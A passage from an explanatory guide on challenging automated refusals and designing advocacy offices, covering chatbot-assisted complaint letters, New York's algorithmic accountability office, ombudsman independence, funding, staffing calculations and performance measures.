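2. **Remove private details.** Cover names, account numbers and medical information before uploading a letter to a public chatbot. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman points out that people can send evidence directly to the office instead.
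3. **Ask for something short.** Tell the chatbot to use only the facts provided, to leave a gap where one is missing, and to stay under a page. Ombudsman WA's *Using AI to Write Complaints*, from Western Australia, suggests asking for a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice that says what they want to happen.
4. **Leave out the law unless the forum needs it.** FSCL, a New Zealand scheme for financial disputes, tells people not to include legal material from AI, partly because chatbots confuse New Zealand law with other countries' law. If an appeal does need a legal rule, find it on an official website and read it.
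5. **Check every fact.** Compare each date, amount and quotation with a document, and delete any sentence that has no support.
6. **Confirm the deadline and the possible remedy.** Take both from the refusal letter or the complaint body. Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Using AI to contact us*, also from New Zealand, warns that AI is often wrong about what its complaint process can achieve.

An insurance appeal over medical necessity has to address the insurer's clinical criteria and may need several pages of medical evidence. The patient's doctor should read it before it is sent.

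Lena, whose lender mistakenly recorded an extra missed payment, needs only a few sentences: "You refused my loan on 3 November. Your file shows two missed payments, but I have missed only one. I attach statements showing every payment. Please correct the file, recalculate my score and tell me the result." She could write this without a chatbot, but only after the lender has shown her the file.

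## Designing and judging an advocacy office

Lena can write her own letter, but someone whose refusal came from an unlawful rule or a faulty model usually needs an office with trained staff and the power to demand records. In 2025 New York City decided to create one, an independent Office of Algorithmic Accountability that would audit the software city agencies use and investigate public complaints, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). The city had until June 2026 to set it up. That August, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the budget included six posts and that City Hall said the work was moving ahead, but the city had announced nothing more.

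### One office or one for each sector

A single advocacy office could share scarce specialists across sectors, while the staff of an office for one sector would know that sector's law better. The same trade-off applies to an AI ombudsman. The Venice Commission leaves each country to choose between the two models for its ombudsmen.

A bill, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (New York City Council, May 2026), would give New York a second office, for complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection law. Someone rejected by software for a subsidised flat in a privately run building might not know which office to call.

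New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce a law on hiring software. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test questions about such software, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Having one phone number, with staff who pass on the whole case so that callers don't have to start again, probably matters more than how many offices there are.

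Separate offices also need to compare their complaints. Britain's energy regulator, an ombudsman scheme and the charity Citizens Advice had agreed to work together, and in 2018 Doteveryone thought the agreement was showing early promise.

### Advocates, investigators or both

Under the original bill for the New York office, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the same staff would assess a tool's risks before an agency used it, receive complaints about it afterwards and take corrective action. They would already know the tool when a complaint came in, which should save time. But if the complaint concerned a fault they had missed, they would be investigating their own mistake. Also, none of these tasks involves taking the complainant's side.

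An office staffed only by advocates is the quickest to start. A charity can run it, but it has to request records under the same laws as everyone else. Investigators can have stronger powers, but they cannot take the client's side.

One organisation can contain both investigators and advocates if each unit has its own head and files. The advocates must be free to challenge what the investigators find. The units can share a phone line, interpreters and written descriptions of how each system works, but an expert who tests software for the investigators should not advise the client in the same case.

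Six people are too few to divide this way. A city or small country would probably do better to pay an independent charity for advocacy and leave investigations to an existing ombudsman.

### Appointing and removing the head

The people who make the decisions should not choose their own investigator. Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member who sponsored the New York office, told StateScoop that officials had not been forthcoming about contracts or whether anyone checked the tools for bias. She concluded that oversight "had to be separate" from the city's technology agency.

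The Venice Commission prefers that parliament elect a public ombudsman by more than a simple majority, after a public call for candidates. The term should be longer than that of the appointing body, and ideally a single term of at least seven years, so that the ombudsman does not need to please anyone to be reappointed. The law should list the few grounds for removal, and removal should require at least as large a majority as election.

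Requiring a large majority can also let one party block an appointment for months. The commission allows ombudsmen to appoint deputies, and the law could let a deputy take over automatically until parliament agrees on a successor.

An office that deals only with companies can accept somewhat weaker protection from the government, since it does not investigate the government. Under the May bill, the city's consumer commissioner would choose the director of the consumer office, and the commissioner has no obvious reason to protect a landlord's software. In Britain, the government plans to let the Treasury appoint the Financial Ombudsman Service's chair and to require Treasury approval for the chief ombudsman, according to the Service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget*. But the Treasury wants a successful financial industry, so it is less neutral than a parliament would be.

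### Tax, levy or case fee

Tax funding suits an office that deals with public agencies, because parliament can set the budget openly and companies have no financial influence over the office. However, the government could cut the budget after a critical report. To guard against this, the Venice Commission says the budget should not be cut during the financial year unless other state institutions also face cuts. It also says that auditors should check whether the office spent its money legally, without judging which investigations it chose.

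A levy on companies provides a steady income, and a fee for each case makes companies that cause more complaints pay more. The Financial Ombudsman Service uses both. For 2026–27, it planned to raise £86 million from its main levy and charge firms £680 a case. Case fees would bring in about two-thirds of its income.

Relying that heavily on case fees can leave an office short of money. The service expected to close 60,000 old complaints about car loan commission that year, and warned that it might have to ask for more funding if it could not. An office paid by the case also loses income when it prevents complaints. It makes more sense to pay for experts and investigations of whole systems from a levy or tax, and to use case fees only for casework.

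Charging the people who bring complaints is harder to defend. The service charges professional representatives £260 a case, or £80 if the consumer wins. A representative who lost 100 cases would owe about £24,000 after the free allowance. The service expected 13,500 cases from representatives in 2026–27, down from 38,200 the year before, and said that the cases now arrived with better evidence. Firms welcomed the fall, while some consumer groups worried that vulnerable people might lose access to help. A new office with a similar charge should exempt charities and anyone else who helps for free.

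### Records and tests

The Venice Commission says an ombudsman should be able to interview officials and set a deadline for their answers. The right to see documents should extend to material normally protected by legal privilege, because in a scheme like Robodebt the most useful document may be the agency's legal advice.

Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights in the EU have a weaker power over AI systems. *Article 77* of the EU AI Act lets them see records kept under the act if they need them for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to ask the market surveillance authority for the records, and it must get them from the company if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. If the records do not show whether a high-risk system has broken the law on fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test and must be closely involved in it.

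Only bodies on a national list have these powers, so an ombudsman should check the list first. The companies' duty to write technical documentation for most high-risk systems has been postponed, so there may be little documentation to see before December 2027. The article requires testing only "within a reasonable time", which could be too late for someone with an appeal pending. A country writing its own law could set a deadline of, say, 30 days and presume in the complainant's favour if the decision-maker missed it. City agencies could get much the same result without a new law by buying software only from suppliers who agree to run test cases for the ombudsman.

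Staff also have to be able to use what they obtain. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* called for changes that would let bodies like the commission "obtain, understand and use" the Article 77 records promptly. In New York, the consumer department's staff read the bias audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own workbook for enforcing the law. Requiring staff to consult an expert in certain cases would be more reliable than letting them decide when to do so.

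### What the office keeps secret

Immigrants may fear that an advocacy office will pass their personal details to other parts of government. The office should therefore tell clients before the first interview what it will keep secret and what the law could force it to reveal.

Companies need some protection as well, and Article 77 requires the bodies that receive their records to keep them confidential. But secrecy could stop an expert from using what one case revealed to help the next client. If an expert discovers that a program ignores diabetes, the company may have a fair claim to keep its code secret, but not that finding. The law should let the office reuse such findings for other clients, and the office should refuse any settlement that prevents it from doing so. Otherwise it would have to pay for the same examination repeatedly.

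### Training and certification

The Financial Ombudsman Service has a "casework academy" that trains new staff and teaches existing staff to handle other kinds of case. New York's consumer department promised training across its divisions after the audit. But the department's staff had ignored their workbook, so supervisors also need to check finished files.

Requiring a certificate could reassure clients and tribunals that an advocate is competent, but it could also exclude experienced community workers who lack the time or money for a course. One compromise is to let anyone help with a form or letter and require a certificate only for access to confidential records about software.

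The exam should resemble the job. Candidates could read 20 closed files and say which ones needed a technical expert and which records they would request. Examiners should count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones, because an advocate who sends every case to an expert will miss none but will use up the budget.

### People who are offline or speak another language

In 2024, 18 bilingual auditors contacted New York City's health department to find out how it treated people with limited English. City Limits reported that they ran into obstacles in 66% of their attempts, such as getting no interpreter or having the call drop after they chose Spanish. Because the phone menu offered Spanish, the department may well have thought it had a Spanish service.

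An advocacy office should have a phone line, a postal address and a desk that people can visit, preferably in a library or advice centre they already use. It should book interpreters itself, because asking a client's child to translate may stop the client from mentioning an illness or a debt. A good website gives staff more time to help people who can't use it.

### How many people the office needs

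Suppose software and officials make 100,000 adverse decisions a year in the area an office covers, and people bring 1% of them to the office. That is more than three times the share of marketplace insurance denials that patients appeal. If each case takes an advocate 12 hours, and a full-time worker has 1,500 hours a year for casework after holidays, training and meetings, the office needs 1,000 × 12 ÷ 1,500 = 8 advocates. If a tenth of the cases also need 30 hours from a technical expert, it needs 100 × 30 ÷ 1,500 = 2 experts.

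Better publicity could raise the share to 3%, which would triple the work. The office can reduce that work by sorting cases early. If 70% of the 3,000 cases need only a phone call and a letter, at 3 hours each, and the rest take 12 hours each, the advocates' work falls to 2,100 × 3 + 900 × 12 = 17,100 hours.

The experts' work falls even further if they examine each system only once. Suppose that 25 of the 30 technical hours per case go on finding out how a system works and five on applying this to the client. If the 300 technical cases involve 12 systems, the experts need 12 × 25 + 300 × 5 = 1,800 hours instead of 9,000.

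| Situation | Cases | Advocates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of decisions reach the office | 1,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 3% reach it | 3,000 | 24 | 6 |
| 3%, and 70% of cases take 3 hours | 3,000 | 11.4 | 6 |
| The same, and experts examine each system once | 3,000 | 11.4 | 1.2 |

Suppliers update their software, so an old examination may not describe the version that refused a new client. If each of the 12 systems changed four times a year and needed a full examination each time, the work would take 2,700 hours a year, or 1.8 experts, which is still far fewer than six. The saving would mostly disappear if every technical case involved a different system, as might happen in an office that dealt mainly with small employers.

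Figures from the Financial Ombudsman Service offer a rough check on the 12 hours. The Service planned to resolve 266,500 cases in 2026–27 with 1,523 investigators, or 175 each. If each works 1,500 hours a year, that is about 8.6 hours a case. But staff had already prepared many of the car-loan cases, and the previous year's figures work out at nearly 11 hours. The Service's investigators do not have to argue for anyone, so an advocate may need longer.

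The example also leaves out managers, receptionists and IT staff. Investigators make up only about half of the service's workforce. The service expected each case to cost £991 in 2026–27, compared with £1,219 the year before. At those rates, 1,000 cases would cost roughly £1 million to £1.2 million, or £10 to £12 for each of the 100,000 adverse decisions.

Interpreting takes time too. If a fifth of the 1,000 cases needed an interpreter and took 18 hours instead of 12, the office would need another 0.8 of an advocate. Unless managers allow for the extra time, staff will look slow when they help clients who need interpreters.

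### What to measure

No single number can show whether an office works, and staff can improve most numbers without helping anyone.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Ask a random sample of people with adverse decisions whether they got help | A good average can hide groups that nobody reaches |
| Time to remedy | Days from the refusal until the person gets the money or service | It looks better if staff close the easy cases and leave the rest open |
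| Overturn rate | Clients' success rate minus that of similar people without the office's help | The two groups may differ in ways nobody recorded |
| Remedies paid | The total, and the amount a typical client received | A few large payments can dominate the total, and it leaves out care or a job |
| Systems corrected | Faults that a new test shows are gone | Ten trivial corrections count for more than one important one |
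| Repeat errors | New cases with a fault that the decision-maker said it had corrected | The number also falls if people stop complaining |

The comparison in the third row matters most for judging the casework. If 60% of 1,000 clients win and 50% of similar people would have won alone, the office has added about 100 wins, although it could truthfully report 600 in its annual report. The fairest way to form the comparison group is by lottery, as in the trials of legal help. An office with more requests than its staff can handle has to turn some people away anyway, so it could set aside urgent cases, choose at random among the rest, and track everyone's outcomes.

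Measuring speed also requires care. The Financial Ombudsman Service used to set a target for the percentage of its open cases that were over a year old. It is switching to the number of old cases because the percentage "perversely benefits" from a longer queue. A thousand old cases are 10% of a queue of 10,000 but only 5% of a queue of 20,000, so the percentage can fall without anyone getting an answer sooner. FHIO's *AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, an article from a British ombudsman scheme, argues that speed matters only if trust, access and outcomes improve too.

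Any office could cheaply copy two of the methods that New York's auditors used. It could pay people to call with invented problems in several languages, which would reveal obstacles that real callers never report because they give up. It could also ask an outsider to recheck a random sample of closed files, as the auditors did when they found 17 possible problems instead of one.

### Signs that an office is failing

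Governments can weaken an ombudsman without abolishing the office. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe gives as examples delayed appointments, unjustified budget cuts and audits, and obstructed access to files. An ombudsman who does not investigate the government is "a communication strategy with a mandate", according to Nadine Mailloux, president of the International Ombudsman Institute.

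Capture by companies may be harder to see. One warning sign would be a company that pays a large share of an office's budget and causes many complaints, but never appears in a published investigation. Rule changes also deserve attention. The British government plans to require the Financial Ombudsman Service to find that a firm acted fairly if it met the relevant rules of the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. This should make decisions more predictable, but the service could no longer object to an unfair way of scoring borrowers if those rules allowed it.

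A small shortage of staff can quickly create a backlog. If eight advocates can close 1,000 cases a year and 1,200 arrive, 600 people will be waiting after three years, which is more than seven months' work. Backlogs can also have causes outside the office. The Financial Ombudsman Service expected to start 2026–27 with 160,700 open cases, more than half of them car-loan complaints held up by litigation and the regulator's work on a compensation scheme. The worrying part of a backlog is therefore the cases that staff could be working on.

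Advocates may choose easy cases if they are judged by how many they close. In the staffing example, an advocate can close 500 three-hour cases a year or 125 twelve-hour ones, so one who takes only the short cases would close four times as many. The manager could reserve a fixed share of each advocate's hours for difficult cases, or give those cases more weight in the target.

An office can also win case after case while the software stays the same, as happened when people challenged their Robodebt debts at the tribunal and won. Staff may not notice a recurring fault if each advocate sees it only once or twice. Pooling their files would show them when a fault recurs, so they could ask the decision-maker how many other people it affected.

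The car-loan complaints show that a general solution can greatly reduce the number of individual complaints. Under the regulator's scheme, lenders are supposed to compensate customers directly, so the Financial Ombudsman Service expected only 7,000 new car-loan complaints in 2026–27, down from 24,500 the year before. Some of those it consulted warned that there could be many more if lenders applied the scheme badly.

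### Whether the money should go to prevention

Some critics will object that an agency could pay for an advocate, call this a safeguard, and keep faulty software that hurts everyone who does not ask for help. The agency might do more good by spending the money on testing the software, writing clearer rules and hiring staff who can correct mistakes.

The numbers can support this objection. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 adverse decisions are wrong, and an office takes 1,000 cases and wins 500. If spending the same money on better testing prevented a tenth of the wrong decisions, it would spare 1,000 people the harm and the work of contesting it. When a fault is already known, correcting it should come before hiring another advocate.

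But prevention can fail just as badly as help. New York City's hiring law tries to prevent harm by requiring employers to get an independent bias audit every year, but the department that enforced it missed most of the possible problems that state auditors found. In 2026 the state comptroller also found that the city had no complete list of its own AI tools and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Even the successful testing in the example leaves 9,000 people with a wrong decision, and they need a way to challenge it.

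Testers can also use complaints to decide where to look. If the 500 wins revealed one fault behind 2,000 refusals, correcting it would help more people than the testing did. The office could turn every confirmed fault into a test case, with the client's personal details removed, for the decision-maker to run before each update. Many respondents to the Financial Ombudsman Service's consultation on its 2026–27 budget urged it to make more use of complaints to prevent harm, and the service plans to publish reports on common problems jointly with the regulator.

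An advocacy office can't do its job unless it is willing to say that a system should stop. The law should let it recommend this publicly, and its head should do so before the staff are overwhelmed. If the office needs 24 advocates instead of 8 because one program keeps making the same mistake, the head should ask the agency to switch the program off before asking for more advocates.
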